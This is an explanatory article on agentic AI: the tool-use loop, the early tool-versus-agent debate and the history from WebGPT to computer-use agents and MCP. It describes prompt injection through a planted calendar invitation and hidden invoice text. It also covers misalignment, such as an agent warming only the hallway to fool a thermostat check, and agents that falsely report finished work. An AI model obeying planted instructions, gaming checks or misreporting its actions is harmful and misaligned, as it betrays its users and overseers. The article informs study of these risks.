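# Agentic AI: why developers give models the power to act, and how the risk grows with what they control

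## What turns a language model into an agent

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next in the text it has received. In a chatbot such as ChatGPT, a person types a question, the model produces an answer, and the person takes any action that follows. Agentic AI is the general name for systems that take some of those actions themselves. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which are functions that read from or change something outside the model, such as a mailbox, a browser or a thermostat. Software runs the model repeatedly, feeding back the tools' results, until a task ends. Since about 2021, developers have extended general-purpose models in this way, from answering questions to operating computers, phones and home appliances.

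A household with an electric boiler, a thermostat that can be set over the internet, and a tariff whose price changes every half hour might ask for help lowering its heating bill. A chatbot would advise heating the water at night and turning the thermostat down when everyone is out, but somebody would still have to look up the prices and change the settings. An agent with suitable tools would read the tariff and the family calendar, then set the thermostat and the boiler itself.

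### The loop

The model in this second case still only produces text. *How tool use works*, a documentation page from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The model writes a request in a fixed format, and other software carries it out. *Function calling*, the equivalent guide from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, describes the same sequence. For the heating bill, it would run roughly as follows.

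1. An application sends the model the family's request together with a list of four tools: read the tariff, read the calendar, set the thermostat, set the boiler's hours. Each entry gives the tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it accepts.
2. The model writes a tool call, a short piece of structured text containing the name of the tariff tool and tomorrow's date. Then it stops.
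3. The surrounding software, which programmers call the harness, reads the call and fetches the prices from the supplier.
4. The harness adds the 48 half-hourly prices to the conversation and sends everything back to the model.
5. The model writes its next call, for the calendar, which shows the parents at work from half past eight until four. Two more calls follow. One lowers the thermostat to 16 °C for those hours, and the other has the boiler heat the water between two and five in the morning, when electricity is cheapest.
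6. The model writes an ordinary sentence instead of a call. The loop ends, and the family reads a summary.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, reduces this to three repeating steps (plan, act, observe). It does not count a system without the loop as an agent, because the loop lets the system respond to what happens. If the boiler rejects a setting, the error message goes back to the model as text, and the next call can try something else.

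Not everyone uses the word so strictly. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Scientific American in *AI Agents with More Autonomy Than Chatbots Are Coming* that his field has for decades regarded all its systems as agents, some of them very simple. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, describes agents as systems that do work for people independently. The programmer Simon Willison once collected 211 definitions from Twitter users, and in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (2025) he settled on "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal" (LLM stands for large language model). An advantage of this definition is that anyone can check whether a system has tools and a loop, whereas independence comes in degrees.

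*Agentic AI Home Energy Management System* (El Makroum, Zwickl-Bernhard and Kranzl, 2025) describes an agent similar to the heating example, but it schedules a washing machine, a dishwasher and an electric-car charger instead of a boiler. The agent's tools fetched Austrian electricity prices, read a Google Calendar, calculated the cost of every possible time window and set a start time for each appliance. The calendar showed only office hours, starting at eight on weekdays, and the model had to infer from this when the car should be ready. Using Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, the agent found the cheapest possible schedule for all three appliances in each of five runs, going round the loop about nine times in about fifteen seconds. It saved the schedules to files and did not operate real appliances.

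A model that only writes text can report an action that never took place. In *LLMs for Agentic Home Energy Management*, Jonah, Moses and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same three kinds of appliance to schedule, using real British half-hourly prices. When the models used the structured call format that their developers provide, they scheduled everything in 97% to 100% of runs. When the harness had to extract the calls from free-form prose instead, every model became less reliable. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then succeeded in only half its runs. In 89% of its failures with a single appliance, it issued no tool call but still returned a fluent confirmation that the job was scheduled. A family could not tell that message from a true one until they found that the washing had not been done.

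### Autonomy, goal complexity and action space

Two agents can run the same loop and still differ greatly in what they can do. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, distinguishes three properties that this depends on. The study catalogued 177,436 tools that developers had published through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard released in November 2024 for connecting agents to tools.

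Autonomy is how far an agent proceeds without a person directing or approving its steps. It depends on how someone has configured the system, not on which tools the agent has. In the heating example, with the same model, tools and request, the harness can hold each thermostat call until a parent taps "approve", a step known as a confirmation, or it can pass the call straight to the device. Stein contrasts the voice assistants Alexa and Siri, which go back to the user at most steps, with Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code, which its user can configure to take many steps from a single prompt.

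Goal complexity is an agent's ability to pursue a high-level objective over a long period by breaking it into parts and adapting the plan. A weak model with no memory from one day to the next can handle a request like "18 degrees at ten tonight". With a stronger model and a lasting memory, but the same four tools and the same approvals, the agent may be able to handle "cut this winter's bill by a fifth without anybody being cold", which takes months of comparing bills with the weather and revising the plan.

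Stein holds that this ability depends on the model and its memory, not on the tools. The home energy tests suggest it is not quite that simple. El Makroum and colleagues used a harness that extracted tool calls from prose and split the work among several specialist agents, and Alibaba's Qwen-3-32B scheduled all three appliances in only one of five runs. Jonah and colleagues used structured calls and a single agent, and the same model scheduled all three every time. The set-ups differed in more than one respect, so it is hard to say which change improved the result, but the way a model reaches its tools clearly affects how large a task it can complete.

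An agent's action space is everything its tools and permissions allow it to do. Suppose the family keeps the same model and approval rules but gives the agent a web browser with access to the family's accounts. The agent, which could previously only reschedule the heating, can now change the electricity supplier. Permissions can also limit how an agent uses a single tool. A thermostat tool may accept any number, or only numbers between 16 and 21. OpenAI advises programmers to define tools so that a call cannot express an invalid state.

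Removing a tool may barely limit an agent if other tools can do the same job. Stein points out that ChatGPT can reach a user's Google Drive files through a dedicated Drive tool, a browser with the user's login, or a code-running tool with the right access key. If a family deletes the thermostat tool but leaves the browser logged in to the thermostat maker's website, they have hardly reduced the agent's action space.

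### Tools that read, reason and act

The browser and the thermostat tool differ in kind, and Stein sorts tools along two lines to capture this. One is direct impact. Reading tools ("perception" tools in the study) fetch information, reasoning tools analyse it, and acting tools change something outside the model. The other is generality. A narrow tool works on one service or device, while a general tool opens an environment without fixed limits. In the heating example the combinations look like this:

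| | Narrow | General |
|---|---|---|
| Reads | The supplier's price list | Web search |
| Reasons | A calculator for the cheapest three hours | An analyser for the terms on any supplier's website |
| Acts | One thermostat | A browser that clicks and types on any site |

The tools in the bottom right-hand cell expand an agent's range of possible actions the most. Acting tools as a whole rose from 27% to 65% of tool downloads, a proxy for use, between November 2024 and February 2026.

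The division into reading, reasoning and acting comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which had held a workshop with about 140 experts. NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, published in August 2025, also classifies tools by whether they have permission only to read or also to write, and by whether they work in a trusted environment. This second scheme reveals a problem that the table doesn't show. The price list comes from the supplier, but a calendar that accepts invitations from outside the family can contain text written by strangers. The calendar tool cannot control the boiler, but it can pass a stranger's text to a model that also has a boiler tool.

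Some of the experts wanted to sort tools by whether their effects can be reversed, which is perhaps the most natural question to ask in a home. A twelve-month supply contract, for example, is harder to undo than a change to the thermostat.

### Mistakes, misuse and misalignment

The Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) groups harms from AI systems by their cause, and Stein uses much the same groups. Three of them can arise with one agent in one house: mistakes, misuse and misalignment.

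A mistake is an error in carrying out what the user wanted. For example, the heating agent reads in the calendar that both parents are at the office, concludes that the house is empty and lets it cool to 16 °C while a grandmother is in the front room. Jonah and colleagues recorded a more mechanical kind of mistake in a scenario where a job had to end by 06:30. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash both wrote the deadline correctly in prose, then committed a start time half an hour too late.

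According to the DeepMind paper, severe harm is much less likely to come from mistakes than from misuse or misalignment, because ordinary safety engineering works well when no adversary is trying to defeat it. This is surely right about the missed deadline. Jonah and colleagues recommend that a simple program check every schedule before any device moves, and *Physically Constrained Agentic AI for Energy Scheduling* (2026) reports a trial of such a check on schedules that included a heat pump. The program sent the errors it found back to the model and blocked every invalid candidate, and all six schedules in the main test eventually passed. But such a program checks a schedule only against the constraints that somebody wrote down, and nobody had written one for the grandmother.

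Misuse means that someone uses an agent for a harmful purpose. That person may be the agent's own user, but if the agent reads outside material, people with no access to it may also be able to misuse it. They can do this through prompt injection, which means planting text in content the agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. For example, a burglar might send a family a calendar invitation for a boiler service, with instructions in the notes for any AI system to switch off the heating and email the dates when the house is empty. For the whole attack to work, the family's agent must read the invitation and have tools to control the heating and send email.

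*What's an AI agent and should you let it pay your bills?*, an explainer from the Singaporean broadcaster CNA, describes a test along these lines by the security firm Cloudsine. The firm's researchers hid instructions in white text on an invoice and had an agent process it in a simulated bank. The agent followed the hidden instructions and redirected the money, even though the researchers did not consider the system especially vulnerable.

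The weakness lies in how language models work. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that developers can train a model to give priority to instructions, or can mark certain passages as data, but the underlying technology does not distinguish between the two. The user's request and the burglar's note reach the model as one stream of text. The agency compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack that smuggles commands into a database. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the agency's view that prompt injection may never have as complete a remedy. The NCSC suggests thinking of the model as a "confusable deputy". The burglar has no authority over the boiler but can use the agent's.

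Misalignment means that the model pursues something its user did not intend. Suppose a family asks an agent to lower its heating bill, but also wants the house to stay comfortable. A misaligned agent might keep the rooms at 14 °C all day and warm the hallway, where the thermostat hangs, just before anyone comes home to check it. The agent's calculations are correct and the bill falls, but the family doesn't get the comfortable house it wanted. Scientific American describes a far more serious case that predates language-model agents. Facebook's algorithms, which aimed to maximise user engagement, promoted hateful content about the Rohingya minority in Myanmar because inflammatory posts increased engagement.

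Misalignment and mistakes can be very hard to tell apart from the outside. In the tests by Jonah and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini broke a household power limit in every run of one scenario, and its schedules looked far cheaper than the best valid one only because they broke the rules. Telling the model that hard limits came before cost did not help. Perhaps it prioritized savings anyway, or perhaps, as a small model, it failed to detect that two appliances overlapped; the schedules are consistent with either. Stein treats mistakes and misalignment together, and observes that the underlying model determines an agent's tendency to go wrong, while the tools determine whether that tendency does any damage. A misaligned agent with only reasoning tools could still deceive the family about its heating but could not turn it off.

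## 2011 to 2020: the early argument over whether AI would stay a tool

Ten years before language models gained tools, people who feared advanced AI were arguing over whether developers could keep it to giving advice, and whether they would want to. Much of the argument goes back to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. People had repeatedly asked GiveWell to assess the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). The institute expected somebody to build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine far more capable than people in every relevant way, which would act to maximise some goal. Its researchers wanted to work out beforehand how to give such a machine a goal compatible with human values, but Karnofsky asked why the machine had to act at all.

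### A planner that stops before acting

His example was Google Maps, which scores the possible routes and displays the best one. The driver can follow it, change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky first described an AGI of this kind on 15 May 2011, in an email to Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who supported the institute. Their exchange was later published as *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (2011). He made the full case a year later in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012).

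In Karnofsky's account, a tool and an agent both start by using the data they have to calculate which action would best achieve some aim. The agent then executes that action, while the tool displays it along with its likely consequences and the alternatives. Karnofsky sketched the tool as a program of a few lines that predicts the outcome of each possible action, scores the outcomes against the user's request and reports the best action. A programmer could turn it into an agent by replacing "report" with "execute".

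Karnofsky distinguished his tool from an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. In the discussions he had read, an oracle was an agent locked in a box, with its own aims and perhaps a reason to deceive the people outside. His tool might misread a question, but like Google Maps, it would have no aims and so no reason to trick its user. He thought it could still be dangerous, because a greedy or malicious owner could use it to design weapons.

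Some critics had told Karnofsky that a good planner needs fresh data, and that collecting data is itself an action. He answered that the tool could recommend what to collect, and that people could stop reviewing some kinds of request once trials had shown that those requests worked as intended. Others expected rival teams to build agents anyway in a race for power. He replied that anyone that reckless would also ignore the institute's safety research, and that the remedy was therefore security measures to stop them.

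Tallinn's objections were more practical. He pointed out that a trivial "master" program could turn the tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next step and carrying out the answer. The harness around today's agents does nearly the same thing. He also expected competing owners to cut the time their systems spent waiting for a person. Karnofsky thought connecting Google Maps to a car was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person".

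### What a person checking the plan can miss

A tool's safety depends on the person who decides whether to follow its recommendation. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern Branwen gives several reasons to doubt that this human decision protects anyone for long. People check less as they come to trust a system. A summary can also leave out the one drawback that matters to the reader, a point Gwern credits to the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong. Suppose a system recommends a cheaper electricity contract to a family, but its summary does not mention that the supplier may cut the power at peak times. The family will approve the contract, but having to approve it will have given them very little protection. Gwern later added some evidence from OpenAI's use of human ratings to train GPT-3 and GPT-4, where raters easily fell for fluent but wrong answers.

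Another problem with oracles is that an answer can change what it describes. If a trusted oracle predicts that a bank will fail, depositors may withdraw their money and make the prediction true. A commenter on Karnofsky's post pointed out that an oracle that scores possible answers by how accurate they will prove might therefore favor self-fulfilling predictions. Another commenter replied that an oracle concerned only with the present question has no reason to influence later ones. That is a reasonable response to the worry about long-term scheming, but a single answer can still cause the bank to fail.

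The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Gwern quotes at length, argued that planning itself could be dangerous. A powerful enough search for the best plan might include planning how to run the search, and the resulting plan could involve acquiring more computers and removing people who might interrupt it. Bostrom concluded that developers might do better to set out to build an agent, because they could then more easily see the criteria that determined its output.

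Armstrong went further in *Tools want to become agents*, arguing that the best plan a tool could find for almost any goal is to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. The plan can use whatever the tool's owner has, such as money, energy and influence, and this includes the tool itself, which may be the most capable resource of all. This need not be explicit in the plan, which could be a complicated scheme that turns the tool into an agent as a side effect, or one that leads people to consult the tool constantly and do whatever it recommends.

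One commenter objected that a tool told to suggest a plan and stop would stop. Armstrong answered that the plan it had already suggested could still create an agent. Another commenter pointed out that Google Maps, asked the way to Tunbridge Wells, does not give the route to Timbuktu. The disagreement is about which plans the tool can consider. Google Maps searches only among routes, and no route includes rebuilding Google Maps. A general planner can consider any action, including rebuilding itself, unless somebody rules that out. Armstrong conceded that he could show his result only in a toy case and that it was an open question how far it generalised.

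### The cost of waiting for a person

Gwern's own case begins with economics. People want to arrive at their destination, he argues, and directions are a poor substitute. A person who has to approve each step also slows the whole process down. He measures the delay with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much a process gains when only part of it becomes faster. If human review takes a fraction *f* of the total time, and a machine does everything else *s* times faster than before, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

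1 / (*f* + (1 − *f*) / *s*)

The speedup can never exceed 1/*f*, however large *s* becomes. If review takes half the time, even a perfect machine can at most double the speed. The table applies the formula to a job that now takes 100 minutes, including review, and assumes the machine's part becomes 100 times faster.

| Review's share today | Speed-up from dropping review today | Limit on speed-up if review stays | Length of job with a machine 100 times faster | Speed-up from dropping review then |
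|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 2 times | 50.5 minutes | 101 times |
| 10% | 1.11 times | 10 times | 10.9 minutes | 12.1 times |
| 1% | 1.01 times | 100 times | 1.99 minutes | 2.01 times |

The bottom row is the most worrying. A one-minute review adds little time to a 100-minute job, and few managers would risk an accident to save that minute. But when the machine finishes its part in 59 seconds, the same one-minute review takes up about half the job, so dropping it roughly doubles the speed.

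Gwern's examples include high-frequency trading, where a firm can't keep many people in the loop and stay profitable, and losses can mount before anyone works out what has gone wrong. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer assistance, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later they mostly picked from the program's suggestions. He says that from about 2007, human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick, increasingly decided games.

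The calculation measures only how long one job takes. Several reviewers working at once, or one reviewer approving a batch, can keep up the number of jobs finished in a day, though somebody has to pay them. The calculation also leaves out what the reviewer knows. A parent may know that a grandmother is at home, which a heating agent cannot find in the calendar. In chess, by contrast, the board shows everything and the person and the program both want to win, so the person has little to add once the program plays better. Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, or even stop it in places, but he expects the pressure to persist.

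### Whether acting makes a system more intelligent

Gwern gives more weight to his second argument, that choosing actions makes a system better even at answering questions. The clearest case is a system that chooses its own data. Suppose it must learn the temperature at which a safety valve opens, somewhere between 0 and 100 degrees, to within a tenth of a degree. It would need roughly a thousand tests at random temperatures, but only ten if it picks each test to halve the remaining range. On simple problems like this one, the number of random examples needed grows in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the tolerated error, while the number of well-chosen examples grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε.

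The same reasoning applies to computation. A program can focus on the informative parts of an input (a technique called attention) and run longer on hard problems than on easy ones. Other programs can choose the settings for training or the design of the next system. Experiments matter most where success is rare. A record of random robot-arm movements would probably contain no successful grip, so a system trained only on that record could not learn to grip anything. A system can make progress if it tries a movement, measures how close it came and adjusts. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, first learned to predict human moves. It then rose from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself.

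Much of this evidence doesn't concern agents in the sense that worried Karnofsky. A program that chooses which part of a photograph to examine still only returns a label, and a language model uses attention whether or not it has any tools. A tool in Karnofsky's sense could do both and still leave the final action to a person. The robot arm and AlphaGo are harder to reconcile with his view, because both learn from the consequences of their own moves. But AlphaGo practiced in simulated games, and its owners could still use the trained program only to advise human players. Karnofsky had raised this possibility with Tallinn in 2011, but he doubted that it would extend to general intelligence, because nobody could simulate the whole world.

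Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can always choose only to communicate, in which case it behaves exactly like a tool. An agent can therefore do everything a tool can, so its best option is at least as good as the tool's.

The proof is mathematically correct, but it compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool. Gwern states that the agent needs enough data to learn when acting does not help, and enough time ahead of it to make up for what it loses by experimenting. The proof also assumes, though he does not say so, that the ability to act requires no extra training or computation, and that the score used in the comparison counts all the harm the agent does. An agent that saves a family £1 a day on heating for 99 days, then lets the pipes freeze on the hundredth at a cost of £500, leaves them £401 worse off than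 if it had done nothing. The ideal agent would have left the heating alone that day, but a real agent has to learn this and may have seen no frozen pipes in training. Even if every assumption holds, the proof shows only that the best agent is no worse than the best tool. Gwern acknowledges that a reader could accept it and still think the two equally intelligent.

By September 2016 Karnofsky had partly changed his mind. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016) he wrote that he had once thought the tool–agent distinction might well explain why experts seemed unconcerned about AI risk. His longer account, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*, explains that he had since seen no AI researchers make that argument. He had also learned more about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, and now thought it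 might make an effective agent much easier to build than an effective tool. He still saw some potential in tools.

### Services and forklifts

Eric Drexler rejected the choice between one great tool and one great agent. *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), his report for the Future of Humanity Institute, describes advanced AI as a growing collection of services that each perform particular tasks. In a house, one service might forecast electricity prices, another propose a schedule, and a third operate the boiler within fixed limits, with no single system pursuing the family's goals as a whole. Agents would be one kind of product among many. Even the research that improves AI could be done by a set of such services, so rapid progress would not require an agent that improves itself. This proposal answers Gwern's second argument fairly well, since every service could use clever search and learning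 within its own limits. It answers the first less well, because a customer who needs ten services connected must still wait for a person to do it, and will pay for a system that does it instead.

Drexler's report appeared in January 2019, a month before OpenAI's first paper on GPT-2, an early large language model. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* criticises the report for neglecting foundation models, which are large models that developers train once and then adapt to many tasks. The critique says the report gave the impression that developers would train a separate model from scratch for every task in the economy. In *"Reframing Superintelligence" + LLMs + 4 years*, Drexler judged that his abstract model still fitted "quite well", though the technology had diverged far from anything he had anticipated.

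In *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"* (2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak observed that developers use the vast majority of the computation for a GPT model to train it to predict how a text continues. Since people can phrase a great many problems as text to continue, a better predictor is a better general problem-solver, but it is still not an agent. He compared it to a forklift, which adds strength to whoever drives it. On this view, most of a system's capability comes from learning to predict a fixed body of data, and making it an agent adds comparatively little.

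Gwern had conceded part of this, writing that reinforcement learning "is a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch". But a small addition can make a large difference to safety, as with Tallinn's master program, which was also trivial but would have carried out the plans.

### What language models bore out

The first large language models were closer to Karnofsky's tool than to Gwern's agent. They became capable across many subjects by predicting text that people had already written, without choosing their data or running experiments. In his second argument, Gwern did not anticipate how capable this training would make them. Karnofsky was also right that a program can separate planning from execution, as today's agents do when they wait for confirmation before acting.

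He was less right about motives. The predictors learned from text full of people pursuing goals, and Gwern noticed that GPT-3 could imitate agents convincingly though nobody had trained it to act. The comparison with Google Maps is therefore weaker than it looked in 2012, even for a model with no tools.

Karnofsky's worst forecast was about how people would behave. Developers trained the predictors further with human ratings and rewards, then connected them to browsers, files and devices, and many reasonable customers were tempted to use them. Nothing suggests that a model had to propose this first, as one does in Armstrong's argument. In 2012, a system administrator commenting under Karnofsky's post had described a more ordinary route, which was to write a program that answers a question and, once it did so reliably, let it act with as little human input as possible. The administrator added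 that learning to do this safely had taken long experience and many errors, and that the programs still behaved unexpectedly.

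## 2021 to 2026: from answering questions to operating a computer

GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, could answer questions only from what it had learned in training. In December 2021, OpenAI researchers connected a version of it to the web. In 2026, developers sell models that operate a whole computer. Most of the steps in between were small, and several worked badly at first.

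### Searching the web

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) gave GPT-3 a text-only web browser. At each step, the model received a written summary of the question and the part of the web page in view, and had to reply with one command from a short list. It could search Bing, follow a link, scroll, find a phrase or copy a passage to use as a reference. Software carried out the command and wrote a new summary, which was the model's only record of what it had done. When the model ended its search or reached the limit on commands, it wrote an answer from the passages it had collected.

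GPT-3 could not do this without further training, because it had not been trained to use the browser's commands. So people used the same browser to answer about 6,000 questions, most of them from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, and the researchers trained the model to imitate them. Other people compared about 21,500 pairs of the model's answers, and the researchers trained a second model on these comparisons to predict which answer a person would prefer. The best system wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one with the highest predicted score. Judges preferred its answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time.

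Nakano and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, with the predicted score as the reward, but this helped less. Judges preferred the resulting model's answers to the plain imitator's 58% of the time, compared with 68% when the best of 64 answers was picked. Nakano's team suggests that one reason may be that the web is unpredictable, so it helps to visit many pages and judge them afterwards. WebGPT could safely make 64 attempts at a question because its commands only read web pages. An agent that books train tickets could not use the same method, because it might buy a ticket on every attempt.

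### Thoughts between actions

Other researchers had found that models solve problems better when they write out their reasoning first, a method called chain-of-thought prompting. But a model that only reasons cannot look anything up. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) had a model alternate between reasoning and acting.

In ReAct's notation, an agent picks each action from a set *A*, based on a context that contains everything it has seen and done. ReAct enlarges the set to *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is all possible text. An action from *L*, called a thought, changes nothing outside the model. The software adds it to the context, where it can influence the next action. In a text-based household game, for example, an agent without thoughts kept trying to take a pepper shaker from a sink that did not contain one. With thoughts, the model can write that the shaker is not there and list other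 places to look.

In the main tests, Yao and colleagues put one to six worked examples in the prompt of Google's PaLM instead of training the model for these tasks. ReAct succeeded more often than systems trained on thousands of examples, by 34 percentage points in the household game and 10 in a simulated online shop. The results were weaker on questions that required facts from several Wikipedia articles. ReAct answered 27.4% correctly, compared with 25.7% for acting without thoughts and 29.4% for reasoning without Wikipedia. The best score, 35.1%, came from switching between ReAct and reasoning alone.

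A manual review of a sample of the Wikipedia runs helps to explain this. When the model only reasoned, invented facts caused 56% of the failures. ReAct had no failures of that kind, but 47% of its failures were reasoning errors, and another 23% followed searches that returned nothing useful. In one frequent reasoning error, the model got stuck repeating the same thoughts and actions.

*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes that the thoughts were responsible for the gains. In its tests, success depended on how closely the examples in the prompt resembled the new task, and even swapping in synonyms could affect it. This is a serious objection to the idea that the models of 2022 planned better because they reasoned between actions. It matters less for later systems, which learn to act during training and need no worked examples. The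 format was still in use in 2026, when the *NorthCUA Technical Report*, from a team at a Shanghai company, described a family of computer-use agents that runs in a "ReAct-style loop".

### Learning when to call a tool

WebGPT needed thousands of human demonstrations to learn to use one browser. *Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) presented a four-step method for teaching a model which tool to call, when to call it and what to enter, using only a handful of examples.

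1. The model read a large collection of ordinary texts and inserted tool calls where they might help. In a sentence stating that 400 of 1,400 participants, or 29%, passed a test, it might insert a call asking a calculator for 400 ÷ 1,400 just before "29%".
2. Software ran each call and recorded the result.
3. A filter deleted every call whose result did not make the following words easier to predict.
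4. The researchers trained the model on the texts with the remaining calls.

The filter uses the model's loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the words that actually came next. A lower loss means a better prediction. Let *L*⁺ be the loss when the call and its result stand in front of those words. Let *L*⁻ be the lower of two other losses, one with no call at all and one with the call but no result. The filter keeps the call only if

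*L*⁻ − *L*⁺ ≥ τ

where τ is a threshold that the researchers chose for each tool. Suppose, in a simplified case with a single word to predict, that the model gives "29%" a probability of 0.05 without help and 0.9 with the calculator's result. The loss falls from about 3.0 to 0.1, so the call passes a threshold of 1. A call to a calendar at the same point would barely change the loss, and the filter would delete it.

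Schick and colleagues used a model with 6.7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and gave it five tools, including a calculator and a Wikipedia search. It clearly beat GPT-3, which is about 25 times larger, on a test of completing factual statements. But they allowed it only one call per text, to prevent it from calling tools endlessly without answering. The filter also works for only some tools. A calculator's result makes a sentence easier to predict, but turning down a thermostat doesn't, so the filter would discard that call.

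### Plugins and planted instructions

In March 2023 OpenAI introduced plugins for ChatGPT, which let outside companies offer their services inside the chatbot. A company published a description of its service, and ChatGPT read it and wrote requests to match. In June OpenAI gave programmers a more general version, called function calling. It had trained its models to recognise when a function on a programmer's list would help and to write a structured call to it, like the one the heating agent writes to set the boiler.

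A month before the plugins appeared, *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) showed a problem with connecting models in this way. People already knew that a user could type instructions that made a chatbot break its own rules. The paper showed that a stranger could do the same by putting instructions in a web page that the model retrieved, much as the burglar does with the calendar invitation. It called this attack indirect prompt injection. The researchers demonstrated it on applications they had built and on Microsoft's Bing Chat.

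WebGPT had also read pages written by strangers, but it could only search and quote, so an instruction planted in one could have done little more than spoil an answer. In the following years, developers gave models tools that could do more.

### Why Auto-GPT disappointed

At the end of March 2023, the game developer Toran Bruce Richards published Auto-GPT, a free program that ran OpenAI's GPT-4 in a loop. A user typed a goal, and the model divided it into smaller tasks and issued commands to search the web, write files or run code. By default the program asked for approval before each command, but a continuous mode skipped this step. Auto-GPT became very popular within weeks, and people gave it goals such as researching a market or starting a business.

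Many runs made no progress. The agent would repeat searches, rewrite its plan repeatedly, or report that it had finished work it had not done, while the user paid for every call to the model. The loops resemble those Yao and colleagues had found in ReAct. GPT-4 could also take in only a limited amount of text at once, so on long tasks its earlier results dropped out or remained only as summaries.

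Above all, the goals were far too large for the model. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, later estimated that GPT-4 could complete half of the software tasks that take a skilled person about three and a half minutes. Auto-GPT's users were asking for work that would take a person days or months. Running the model in a loop allowed it to take any number of steps but did not make each step more reliable.

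### How small errors multiply

If an agent must get all *n* steps of a task right, and gets each one right with probability *p*, it will complete the task with probability *pⁿ*.

| Steps in the task | 95% success per step | 99% success per step | 99.9% success per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 36% | 82% | 98% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% | 90% |
| 300 | less than 0.0001% | 5% | 74% |

An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time would fail almost two thirds of its 20-step tasks. This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never recovers from one, neither of which is true of real agents.

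Errors tend to cluster in certain tasks. If an agent gets every step right in half of its tasks and 90% of steps right in the other half, because they use software it handles less well, its average is still 95% per step. But it will complete 56% of its 20-step tasks, instead of the 36% it would complete if errors were spread evenly. Within a single task, however, an error can lead to more errors. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) describes experiments in which this happened, at least in models that did not reason before answering. When Alibaba's Qwen3 did reason first, its accuracy stayed fairly stable even at the hundredth turn.

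Recovering from errors can change the result more. If an agent notices and repairs a share *r* of its errors, the probability that a step ends up right rises from *p* to *p* + (1 − *p*)*r*. An agent that initially gets 95% of steps right and repairs four out of five errors reaches 99%, and completes 82% of its 20-step tasks. But an agent that keeps checking its work may also replace something right with something wrong. *The Ineliminable Anchor* notes that this can happen when people prompt models to reconsider their answers. If the same agent also spoils one correct step in a hundred, it completes only 67% of its 20-step tasks.

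An agent can fix some errors, such as a wrong date in a form, but it cannot undo others, such as sending the wrong email.

### Using the screen

Up to this point, a model could use a service only if somebody had built a tool for it. In October 2024, Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* announced a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate ordinary software through the screen, mouse and keyboard. The loop is the same as before, except that the harness sends the model screenshots. To click a "Save" button, for instance, the model works out how many pixels across and down to move the cursor, and writes a call with that position. The harness moves the cursor there, clicks, and sends back a new screenshot so the model can see the result.

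Anthropic described accurate pixel counting as critical because Claude could not click in the right place without it. The company trained Claude on only a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, without internet access, and was surprised by how quickly the skill carried over to other software. Claude also corrected itself and tried again when it met an obstacle.

*OSWorld* (2024) tests models on 369 tasks in real software, and a program checks after each attempt whether the task was done. The median original task takes a person about two minutes. Claude scored 14.9%, almost twice the 7.7% of the next best model. People generally score 70% to 75%.

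Claude was slow and could not yet drag or zoom. Because it saw the screen as a series of screenshots, it could miss a message that appeared only briefly. While Anthropic's staff were recording a demonstration, Claude accidentally stopped the recording and permanently lost all the footage. In another recording, it left a programming task to look at photographs of Yellowstone National Park. Anthropic also warned about prompt injection, since a screenshot can contain planted instructions just as a web page can.

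OpenAI followed in January 2025 with Operator, an agent that used a web browser through the same cycle of screenshots and clicks. It had the user take over to enter passwords and asked for confirmation before steps such as placing an order. Operator ran on a model OpenAI called Computer-Using Agent. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) treats that model as part of a shift from testing models on text to testing their "pixel-level motor control".

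### A standard plug for tools

Connecting agents to tools directly was still faster and more reliable than clicking, but programmers had to write each connection. Connecting ten applications to twenty services, for example, could require 200 separate connections. In November 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for these connections. With MCP, each service needs one server and each application needs one client, so the same example requires 30 pieces of software instead of 200.

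An application requests the server's list of tools, passes it to the model and sends the model's calls to the server in the standard form. An agent can therefore gain tools that did not exist when its developers built it. This allowed the collection of tools that Stein studied to grow so large in little over a year.

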